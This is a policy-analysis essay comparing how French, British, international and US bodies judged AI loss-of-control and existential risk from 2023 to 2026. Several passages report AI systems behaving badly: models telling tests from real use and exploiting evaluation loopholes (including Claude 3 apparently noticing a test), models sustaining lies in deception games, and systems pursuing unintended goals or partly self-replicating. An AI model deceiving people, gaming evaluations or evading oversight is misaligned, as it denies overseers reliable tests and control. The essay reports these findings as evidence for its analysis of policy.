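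OPECST did more work than the government's commission on the question of what AI might become, but its parliamentarians wrote more about the people who feared the danger than about their arguments. They sorted participants in the debate into "techno-pessimists", moderate pessimists and "techno-optimists". They spent most of the discussion on the first group, including a two-page history of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Drawing on testimony from the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and the essayist Laurent Alexandre, they suggested that some warnings about AI serve to promote products such as Elon Musk's brain implants. They concluded that a "very hypothetical" existential risk was not a rational reason to embrace transhumanism.

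That conclusion is reasonable, but a person can fear a loss of control and still reject brain implants. Musk's motives also have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. The classification is somewhat inconsistent too. The parliamentarians associated the techno-pessimists with calls for a moratorium and listed Bengio among the signatories of the pause letter, but chose him as the leading example of a moderate. At his hearing, he described himself as "agnostic" about AGI. They judged his position better founded in science than the techno-pessimists', but objected that it still took an existential risk as its premise. An agnostic's case for precaution requires only that nobody can exclude the risk, and the parliamentarians had already accepted that nobody can.

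They were more sympathetic to the optimists, represented by Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and met them in New York. LeCun expected AGI in the distant future but thought that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, would not bring it much closer. In his view AI still lacked common sense, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan complex tasks. Russell had told the Lords much the same about planning. The two men agreed about what AI lacked but not about how soon researchers would supply it, so much of the dispute between the camps was about the speed of research.

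OPECST therefore agreed with the government's commission that existential risk should not drive policy, although its discussion of the risk does not mention the commission. Their educational aims were also similar, since the commission wanted to "dedemonize" AI and OPECST had recommended demystifying it since 2017. Unlike the commission, OPECST asked about future systems, which was the right question, and admitted that specialists' concern was a good reason to examine their arguments. I think its agreement adds only a little support to the commission's verdict, because so much of OPECST's case is about who the pessimists are.

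During testing by its developer, Anthropic, the model Claude 3 remarked, unprompted, that it seemed to be taking a test. The parliamentarians presented this in their report as a possible sign of reflection, but did not consider what it would mean for safety if a model could tell when people were testing it.

### The same word, "hypothetical", in London

In October 2023 the British government published several papers to prepare for the Bletchley summit, with a note that they did not represent government policy. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, the main one, describes the same two routes to a loss of control that the Lords later outlined. To take control actively, a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so despite people trying to stop it.

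The paper cites early evidence about ability. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that had a built-in opinion, and afterwards agreed with that opinion considerably more often. Models could also maintain consistent lies in simple deception games, and larger models lied more persuasively. No model could yet survive and copy itself on the internet unaided, though some could do parts of the task. On disposition, the paper notes that researchers had often seen systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory.

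The UK government still did not predict a disaster. It wrote that many experts considered a permanent and catastrophic loss of control very unlikely, that many others considered it a real possibility, and that the risk remained "hypothetical and hotly disputed". The French commission also called the risk "hypothetical" and concluded that it should not dominate policy, while the UK government concluded that it required further research "regardless of likelihood". These conclusions are compatible, but the British paper presented the arguments and showed that experts disagreed.

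In its annex on future risks, the Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models. It added that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely, because AI systems would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The UK government also wrote that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, not from the number of tasks at which it matches a human. The French commission got this point wrong five months later.

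The annex, one of the papers Britain wrote for a safety summit, also includes the main arguments for discounting the risk. It notes that many of those who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and that neglecting clear present risks to concentrate on unpredictable future ones would be inefficient.

The Lords committee cited these papers repeatedly and took from them the 10% figure for human-level AI by 2035, so it was working from much of the same evidence a few months later. The officials wrote that they could not rule out an existential threat, while the committee called the concern exaggerated. Both could be right, since nobody has ruled out a remote chance, but each emphasised a different half of the finding. The officials were preparing a summit on safety, and the committee thought that safety already had too much of the government's attention.

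### What the international scientists agreed on

The first version of the International AI Safety Report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), describes the likelihood of extreme control failures as "highly contentious." It warns that expert opinion can offer guidance but cannot replace research, of which there was little.

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, calls loss of control a hypothetical future scenario that would require abilities well beyond those of existing systems. But it adds that researchers had seen "modest advancement" towards such abilities since the previous May, and that managing the risk could require substantial preparation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda published later that year, quotes the report's finding of a "broad consensus"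 that current general-purpose AI could not pose the risk.

The consensus that present systems are weak matters because sceptics often present it as their own conclusion. The French commission treated this weakness as a reason not to be afraid. The international scientists also accepted it, but went on to ask what would have to change, how fast it was changing and how long a response would take to prepare.

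In the 2026 edition, experts still disagreed widely about how likely the danger was, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But the tests had become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguished a test from real use, as Claude 3 had seemed to do, and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. This weakens any reassurance based on tests that found nothing, though it does not make a disaster probable.

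They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The sceptical bodies were alert to the risk of acting too early, and the Lords recalled the old British law that made someone walk in front of motor cars with a red flag. These bodies said less about the risk of waiting, although the Lords also mentioned that Britain took until 1983 to make drivers wear seat belts.

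Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the review's text, and his leadership could make it lean towards concern. But the senior advisers to the 2026 edition included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of predictions of AI catastrophe, as well as Hinton and Russell. Another adviser, Gaël Varoquaux, had sat on the French commission. Advisers do not necessarily endorse the result, but Varoquaux's role in both suggests that the two bodies did not differ simply because they consulted separate groups of experts.

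### Shared facts and different mandates

| Body | Mandate | Evidence cited on extreme risk | Verdict | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | Inform the Bletchley summit | Laboratory studies, expert consultation, surveys | Cannot rule out an existential threat; more research needed | Experts sharply divided |
| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024 | Examine language models over three years | Witnesses, submissions, the UK government's papers | Highly likely not within a decade; concerns "exaggerated" | Remote chance; long-term likelihood disputed |
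| French AI Commission, March 2024 | Help France catch up in AI | One experiment on biological attacks | Today's AI will not end humanity | Future danger "hypothetical"; expert disagreement not mentioned |
| Sabatou and colleagues, November 2024 | Advise the French parliament on science | Hearings, trends in AI performance | Less probable than AGI; "very hypothetical" | Nobody can be certain that the risk exists |
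| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 and 2026 | Review the science without recommending policy | Published research, expert review | Current AI not capable of it; abilities growing | Views range from implausible to likely |

None of these bodies thought that the AI of its time could end humanity, and none claimed to know that future AI never would. They differed over how much attention a poorly understood danger deserves, and their answers matched their mandates fairly closely. Bodies charged with studying risk called for research and preparation, while those also concerned with national competitiveness warned against distraction. Britain's domestic security service fits the pattern too. According to the House of Lords Library, its head, Ken McCallum, included AI systems that might evade human control in his annual update on threats in October 2025, but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood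 movie scenarios".

The Lords committee remains the best example of scepticism that came at least partly from evidence. It described the danger, heard a leading scientist who feared it, acknowledged that experts disagreed and made a forecast that events could refute. Evidence can explain its view that the risk was small over ten years, but not the word "exaggerated" or the advice not to be distracted, which depend on what else the committee wanted the government to do. The French commission did much less to show that evidence had shaped its view.

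OPECST was more dismissive than the British officials, even though it wrote more than a year later, when models were much more capable. If growing ability were the only relevant evidence, one would expect the later report to be less dismissive. But OPECST wrote in the same month that the press reported progress was slowing, so it may have been responding to that news.

Five bodies are too few to separate these explanations. France and Britain differ in more than the mandates they gave their experts, and membership, date and political mood also varied from case to case. Nor are the reports independent of one another. The Lords relied on the British government's papers, OPECST heard Bengio and cited his interim report, and Russell testified to the Lords and advised Bengio. When these bodies agree that current systems are too weak, they may partly be repeating each other.

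A mandate can steer experts towards a conclusion, but it can also reflect what a government already believed when it chose the question. Britain commissioned papers on risk because its prime minister had decided to hold a safety summit, and France appointed a commission on competitiveness because its government feared falling behind.

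## How the Paris summit of 2025 treated existential risk

Macron's government hosted the next international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and its fear of falling behind influenced the event. Macron chose Anne Bouverot, who had just co-chaired the French commission, to organise it. Because she shaped both, the summit's view of existential risk is not independent of the commission's.

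### From "Safety" to "Action"

Britain had called its meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit, and France called its own the AI Action Summit. Bouverot explained the change in July 2024 on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024), an American forum for officials and AI experts. She said that after two summits that had produced voluntary promises, people wanted concrete results. She also dropped the word "safety" because, in her view, it draws attention to risks and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". She asked what a summit about frontier models would mean to citizens around the world, and preferred to talk about how AI could detect cancers or improve education.

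These are views about priorities, and Bouverot did not claim on the podcast that extreme risks were small. She came closest when the host asked about a large computer outage that day. She replied that chatbots are not critical systems and that losing access to one is annoying but will not delay a flight. That is true of an outage, but it does not address the worry that people could lose control of an AI system and be unable to stop it.

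The interview took place while Joe Biden was still president, almost four months before the American election. In the same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that France had "deprioritized" the misuse and loss of control of frontier models to promote its own vision of AI governance. The Trump administration may have put pressure on the summit later, but it cannot be why the French organisers turned away from safety.

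### Where safety appeared in the programme

The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. They placed safety under trust. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they promised work on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use and the manipulation of information. They did not mention AI systems escaping human control, although ministers from France and 26 other countries had named that danger in Seoul nine months earlier. In the section on public interest AI, the envoy in charge wrote that "society must remain in control", but he was concerned about a few private companies owning the technology. The French commission had a similar concern when it warned of losing control of "our future".

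The organisers devoted four pages of the press kit to France's start-ups, engineers and nuclear electricity before they came to the aims of the summit, and one page to trust. A press kit is meant to advertise an event, so a careful analysis of threats shouldn't be expected in it, but the use of space gives some idea of what the organisers wanted to advertise. However, they also scheduled a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts would practise handling a crisis.

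The International AI Safety Report had come out shortly before the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that the organisers had relegated discussion of it to a back room. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary in an AI policy newsletter, gives the same account. Both writers wanted more attention to extreme risks and may have exaggerated the snub. But ITU's *AI Action Summit Report*, which is more favourable to the organisers, also describes the scientific review as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". This complaint is odd because the scientists had not recommended any rules, and it seems that by then merely describing the risks sounded like a call for regulation.

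Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit. Many did, according to CSIS, but none presented its framework at the event, and companies used the stage to show new products. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that participants had hastily organised the presentations on frameworks and new security threats, which took place in hotels around Paris.

Bouverot had said on the podcast that she wanted to take stock of the existing voluntary commitments rather than seek new ones. She argued that voluntary promises rely on trust, and that it would be better to set standards and have companies publish how they measure up. Taking stock would have meant comparing each company's framework with what it had promised. In the final declaration, the participating governments only "note" the commitments. They also included none of the risk thresholds that ministers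 in Seoul had hoped to have ready for Paris.

### What Anne Bouverot said

Transformer accused Bouverot of dismissing existential risks as "science fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that delegates heard the same message from the opening address onwards. Neither quotes a full sentence, but the Chinese news agency Xinhua did. In its report, which China Daily ran as *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), Bouverot said it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI".

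That sentence does not mention extinction or loss of control, and could simply mean that people should stop picturing robots from films and look at what the software does in hospitals. Bouverot had used the phrase this way before, writing in the press kit that she wanted to "demystify" AI, "in a shift from science fiction to reality". Five days before the summit, she told members of the French parliament that the more people understand AI and experiment with it, the more they see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). The United Nations Secretary-General, who was not playing down any danger, also told the summit that AI had gone from "the stuff of science fiction" to a powerful force.

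But an interview that Bouverot gave shortly before the summit supports her critics' reading. The agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control, and she explained the omission by saying, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She also said that the Bletchley summit took place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when there was "a bit of a science fiction moment". Bletchley had concentrated on catastrophic risks, so she was at least partly talking about them. After the Paris summit she told Science|Business that fears about AI used to be "broad and almost science fiction-like" and had become more focused.

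Bouverot's claims on record are narrower than those her critics reported. She said there was no evidence that AI could escape human control, and she associated the mood of 2023 with science fiction. None of these accounts quotes her as saying that human extinction is impossible, or even unlikely.

Her remark about evidence is the closest the organisers came to judging the risk. Like the commission's claim about "today's AI", it covers only the present. The international scientists agreed with her if she meant that existing systems could not escape control, but not if she meant that nothing pointed to a future danger, since they had just reported modest progress towards the abilities a system would need to escape. Laboratory experiments from the previous December are also relevant to that future danger. She named no study for either claim.

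Bouverot did not reject all warnings about AI. In the same opening speech, she told delegates that AI's current environmental path was unsustainable, Milmo (2025) reported in the Guardian article *'Engine of inequality'*. That forecast was also about the future, but it rested on energy use that people could already measure.

### Vance and "AI opportunity"

JD Vance addressed the leaders on the second day, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he began by saying that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He compared AI to the steam engine and feared that too much regulation would deter the people who might develop it.

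Vance also questioned the motives of those who ask for safety rules, saying that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already have an advantage in the market. When a large company asks for such a rule, he said, governments should ask whether it would help the public or the company. That is a sensible question about any regulation, but the answer does not show whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

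Vance's description did not fit all the large companies at the summit. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, also called for faster progress in his speech. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was closer to Vance's description. He called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it had done too little to prepare for threats to safety.

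Vance described AI as dangerous in the hands of adversaries, and he promised to stop them from obtaining AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He gave no view on whether humans could lose control of AI. His prediction that AI "will never replace human beings" was about jobs.

### The declaration and the countries that refused to sign it

The final declaration is a few paragraphs long. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories list priorities such as narrowing digital divides, making AI sustainable, helping workers and coordinating international governance. They announce a platform for public interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

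The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", wrote that its benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and praised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. CSIS therefore overstated slightly when it found that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the signatories did not explain what AI should be safe from. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the threat to "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading content.

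The summit's statement was ready before the speeches began. Transformer had leaked a draft the week before and later found that the final version was identical. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to national delegations dated 7 February, already presents the text as the statement "to be adopted". Stuart Russell called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

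The United States refused to sign the summit declaration. According to the Times report *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, the Trump administration opposed the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed to remove it. This agrees with the reasons CSIS reported.

Torchio (2025) gives a different explanation in *The Paris Summit*, published by the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels. Torchio wrote that the American delegation had specifically objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. If this was why the United States refused to sign, the refusal would partly be a judgement about existential risk. But Torchio gives no source. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists the same three items and attributes them to a Times report from the first day of the summit that the United States had stipulated what the statement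 must leave out. The two commentaries therefore probably rely on the same news story.

The signatories referred to the UN several times in the declaration and to AI's energy use at some length, so if American negotiators made all three demands, France rejected two of them. The text does omit existential risk, but so did the draft that leaked the week before. The Americans may have had the subject removed in the first weeks of Trump's presidency, but it seems more likely that it was never included, given what Bouverot had been saying since July. Torchio may be right that American officials did not want existential risk mentioned, but that cannot explain why they refused to sign, because the declaration did not mention it.

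Britain also refused to sign. At first the prime minister's spokesman would say only that Britain signs what is in its national interest, Dawn reported. Later that day he told journalists that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain thus wanted the declaration to say more about one kind of danger, which was nearly the opposite of the American complaint. Britain is also unlikely to have shared the American objection to the word "sustainable", since it signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

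Not everyone believed the official reason. The Times wrote that the British government appeared to have sided with the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Matt Warman, a former minister who ran an AI trade association, said Britain was right to do all it could to attract American investment. Britain's security concerns could have been sincere even if it was also glad to please the United States.

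Within days of the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* treats this as part of a general demotion of safety. The new name also fits the reason Britain had just given for not signing. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes an earlier warning from Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who represented Britain in Paris, that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". "Security" suggests hackers and weapons more than AI escaping its developers' control, so the change could have signalled narrower work. Establishing whether it did would require looking at what the institute went on to test.

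### The €109 billion

Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors and company founders (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, from French and foreign companies. He told the audience that they had to "choose Europe and France for AI", and added that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

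Much of Macron's speech was a sales pitch for data centres. He said France had identified 35 sites for them and had exported about 90 terawatt-hours of surplus electricity the year before, with most of its supply coming from nuclear power. He contrasted Trump's promise to "drill, baby, drill" with France, where investors could "plug, baby, plug". He promised to simplify regulation and to approve projects on a strict timetable, like the one used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral. The protections he promised were for copyright, human creativity and young people. The next day Ursula von der Leyen presented a European plan worth €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

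The organisers' own explanations are better evidence of why they neglected existential risk than the pledges are, since Sunak had wanted investment too. Bouverot told the parliamentarians that the summit had a "clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She had also said that talking about safety holds people back. Someone who believes both has an economic reason to talk less about danger, whatever the evidence about it.

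During a hearing of about two hours, the parliamentarians asked about the Chinese company DeepSeek, data centres, jobs, energy, child abuse images and discrimination. Existential risk came up once, when Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the foreign ministry, described a worldwide debate between techno-optimists and "alarmists", and nobody followed up. French politicians from many parties were worried about dependence on American and Chinese technology, and the summit addressed that concern.

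Speaking after Vance, Macron agreed that governments should cut red tape, but said that without regulation people would not trust AI and would end up rejecting it. Industrial policy may explain the French attitude, but Macron still saw some commercial value in rules.

### The case for the organisers

Many people thought France had corrected a mistake. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in their commentary *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from safety "rhetoric, focused on existential threats", but called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, had argued that talk of existential harm drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could do now. Ministers had limited time, and AI was already affecting jobs, elections and electricity grids.

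The summit did not do much about present harms, which weakens this defence. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of them was "notably muted" as well. CSIS found few concrete actions in the declaration and no substantial commitments on the environment. The organisers therefore seem to have shifted some attention from extreme risks to promoting AI.

Inclusion is a better argument for the summit's approach. Bletchley's declaration had 29 signatories and the Seoul leaders' declaration had 11, while Canada's copy of the Paris text lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union. According to the press kit, only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, and 119 took part in none. Bouverot said that countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia kept asking for computing power, data and training. A government without a large data centre may reasonably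 care more about access to AI than about how other countries' frontier models behave.

But the people of those countries would also die if humanity went extinct, and they have the least influence over the companies that might cause it. Inviting more countries made agreement harder, as CSIS noted, and this may explain why the text is so vague. The organisers still controlled the programme, however, and did not have to leave existential risk out of it. Even China and the United States had agreed, in the Bletchley declaration, to a sentence about "issues of control".

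The organisers' remaining defence is that the science is in doubt. Bouverot said in the interview before the summit that she wanted to work from scientific consensus, "whatever level of consensus is reached". That is a good principle, and the International AI Safety Report had just set out where scientists agreed and disagreed about loss of control. By her own standard, the organisers could have presented the report's findings to the leaders and let them decide how to respond.

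The declaration is a policy statement, the speeches by Macron and Vance were about investment and regulation, and Bouverot's judgement about loss of control was a short answer to an interviewer. None of these is an assessment, which would give reasons and evidence for a judgement about a risk. The summit is good evidence of what the French and American governments wanted to talk about, but it adds almost nothing to what was known about the danger. The only real assessment in Paris was the one in the back room. The signatories did not mention it in their declaration, although they reaffirmed their commitment to set up a new scientific panel on AI at the UN.

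## How US agencies dropped safety language in 2025

The US began to change course three weeks before Vance spoke in Paris, when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Over the next six months, his administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute and, reportedly, from its instructions to research partners. It kept much of the safety work, including tests of whether AI models could help people make weapons.

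### One revocation among 78

Biden had issued his order, titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", in October 2023. He directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report how they trained and tested them. His definition of such models included ones that could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, and ones that could evade human control through deception. He did not mention extinction. Brookings, a Washington think tank, pointed out that most of the order's measures told agencies to build up their own AI expertise, so revoking all of it might seem unnecessary.

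Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancels 78 of the previous administration's orders and memoranda. The AI order is the 59th item, between one on Covid-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In his statement of purpose, Trump complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

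Three days later, Trump gave his reasons in a replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Trump wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

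The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's order "dangerous", meaning dangerous to innovation and to American leadership, because it had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. The fact sheet also presented the revocation as part of the new order, but the White House confirmed in a letter to Congress in March that the order of 20 January had already revoked Biden's. The 20 January order gave no reason specific to AI, and Trump's officials supplied the reasons afterwards.

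The replacement order required three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They had to identify actions that conflicted with the policy of AI dominance or might "present obstacles to" it, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. Under that test, a safety rule that slowed companies down would count as an obstacle whether or not the danger it addressed was real.

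The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instructions to demand reports from developers, so the government had to rely on companies that chose to cooperate.

### New terms for research partners

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute had agreed in August 2024 to cooperate with two leading developers on research and testing. The institute also had a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations that worked on ways of measuring AI systems.

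In February, Axios (2025) reported that the new administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. The firings affected probationary staff across the federal government, and most of the institute's employees were on probation because the institute was new, so the firings were not necessarily an attack on AI safety. This does not explain the decision to leave the institute's staff out of the delegation to Paris.

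Administration officials also differed in how they spoke about NIST, the institute's parent agency. At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, the incoming commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's work on AI and called its scientists some of the greatest in the world, Fortune (2025) noted.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement. The list of skills NIST wanted from them no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and NIST now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". That phrase comes from Trump's January order and is the best available clue to why NIST made the change.

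The choice of deleted terms suggests that somebody was removing the previous administration's vocabulary. AI safety can refer to preventing anything from rude chatbot replies to extinction, but AI fairness is mostly about discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. An official who had studied the evidence on extinction and found it weak would have had no reason to delete fairness as well.

NIST completed the change in May 2026 by removing "Safety" from the consortium's name. In its announcement, NIST cited Trump's January order and the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. When members describe their work in public, they may now use only a set text about promoting the "innovative and secure" development and use of AI, which is reproduced in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

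The work seems to have changed less than the language. NIST wrote that much of the consortium's earlier work would continue, and it restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another group will look for ways to deal with misinformation and faulty reasoning in language models, so that intelligence analysts can rely on the models. This is surprising, since the Action Plan had told NIST to delete references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risks. None of the six groups is devoted to loss of control.

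FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, a trade-press report, describes the renaming as part of a continuing move away from safety. It adds that NIST had published no records of the group's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is hard for outsiders to say how much the consortium lost.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that for far too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of ...", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

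This complaint is strange because the institute tested models by agreement with their developers and could not ban or censor anything. Lutnick did not name a standard that had held a company back, or a case in which anyone had used national security as a pretext for censorship. He also did not claim that the institute had exaggerated any danger.

Much of the work the department then listed for CAISI would have suited the old institute. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and help them secure their systems. It would also lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, working with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Finally, it would examine foreign AI systems for backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider take over or sabotage a system.

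CAISI would also represent the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a task that was harder to reconcile with testing. If its tests revealed a serious danger in an American model, publishing the results could give foreign governments an argument for the rules it was supposed to oppose.

The department wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This is a sensible standard for a laboratory, where a tester can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. For existential risk, it is the most important phrase in the statement, because nobody can demonstrate in advance a danger that would appear only in a later, more capable model. The phrase is the closest the department came to calling loss of control unproven, though it did not mention loss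 of control or explain why it chose that standard.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, in a statement published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the new name marked a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on hacking and weapons, but Carvao has the better case on existential risk, because a body that looks mainly for dangers it can already demonstrate will have little time for long-term ones.

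### What the Action Plan kept

The White House set out its whole AI policy on 23 July in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They compared AI to the space race, wrote that the country must win it, and promised to clear away "red tape". They also wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In January the White House had complained of burdensome requirements that already existed, but by July it was also objecting to rules that Biden had never made.

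America's AI Action Plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling the risks of AI. The plan did not list safety among the subjects to remove. The three it did list were familiar targets in American party politics, and none of them has much to do with whether people could lose control of AI.

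The plan's technical sections would have fit in a document about AI safety. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a database copy of the text, includes a section on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model and why it produces a particular output. Control research develops ways to keep an AI system within limits even if it misbehaves. Robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

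In arguing for this research, the White House wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a specific answer. It said this makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, and the model therefore hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also wanted a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

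People who fear a loss of control start from the same facts, but the White House concluded only that the armed forces could not yet make full use of such models. It did not ask what might happen if a much more capable model pursued the wrong goal. The research could still help with both problems. If a tool can show why a model misread a satellite image, it might also help to show whether a model is deceiving its users. Officials could therefore justify work that safety researchers wanted without using the researchers' language.

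The White House also wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the ...", especially through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that because American models were the most advanced, adversaries would probably soon have the dangerous capabilities found in them. It wanted CAISI to test frontier models with their developers, and federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers to do the work.

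Despite its dislike of regulation, the White House went further on biology and proposed a binding rule. Because AI could help people make harmful pathogens, every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wanted mechanisms to enforce this rather than relying on institutions' promises to comply. It took this danger more seriously than the French commission had.

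Officials were willing to prepare for weapons risks that they expected only "in the near future", so they could not consistently have justified the administration's silence about loss of control by saying that they acted only on proven dangers. They did not explain why they planned for some future dangers and not others.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put tests of frontier models first among the plan's promising proposals, but cautioned in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. A commentary in Insurance Journal, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), criticizes the plan for the omissions listed in its title. The plan comes closest to addressing them in its introduction, where the three officials promised to "monitor for emerging and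 unforeseen risks from AI" and called for "constant vigilance". The French commission had also called for vigilance without asking anyone to watch for a loss of control.

On paper, the administration changed its language more than its work. The main exception is reporting by developers, which Biden had wanted to make compulsory. The comparison is limited because the Action Plan is a list of recommendations with no budget. An agency could keep a task but lose the staff who did it, which was a real possibility after the February firings.

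### No published weighing of the evidence

In these documents, the US government discounted existential risk by not mentioning it, rather than by weighing the evidence and finding it weak. The January orders, the fact sheet, Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan contain no estimate of the risk, no study of loss of control and no acknowledgement that experts disagree. The notes to the Action Plan's opening pages cite executive orders, statutes, NIST's framework and Vance's speech in Paris, but no research on the dangers of AI. By contrast, the Lords committee and even the French commission had given a reason for their scepticism.

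An unpublished assessment of extreme risks from AI could exist. On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days, including one on AI from October 2024. That review might have included an expert judgement about extreme risks. But Trump had asked whether the memoranda harmed "national security, domestic resilience, and American values", so the adviser could have answered him fully without considering whether AI was dangerous.

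Biden had not weighed the evidence on existential risk in his order either, so Trump could revoke the order without overturning any official finding on that risk.

### David Sacks on the "doomer narratives"

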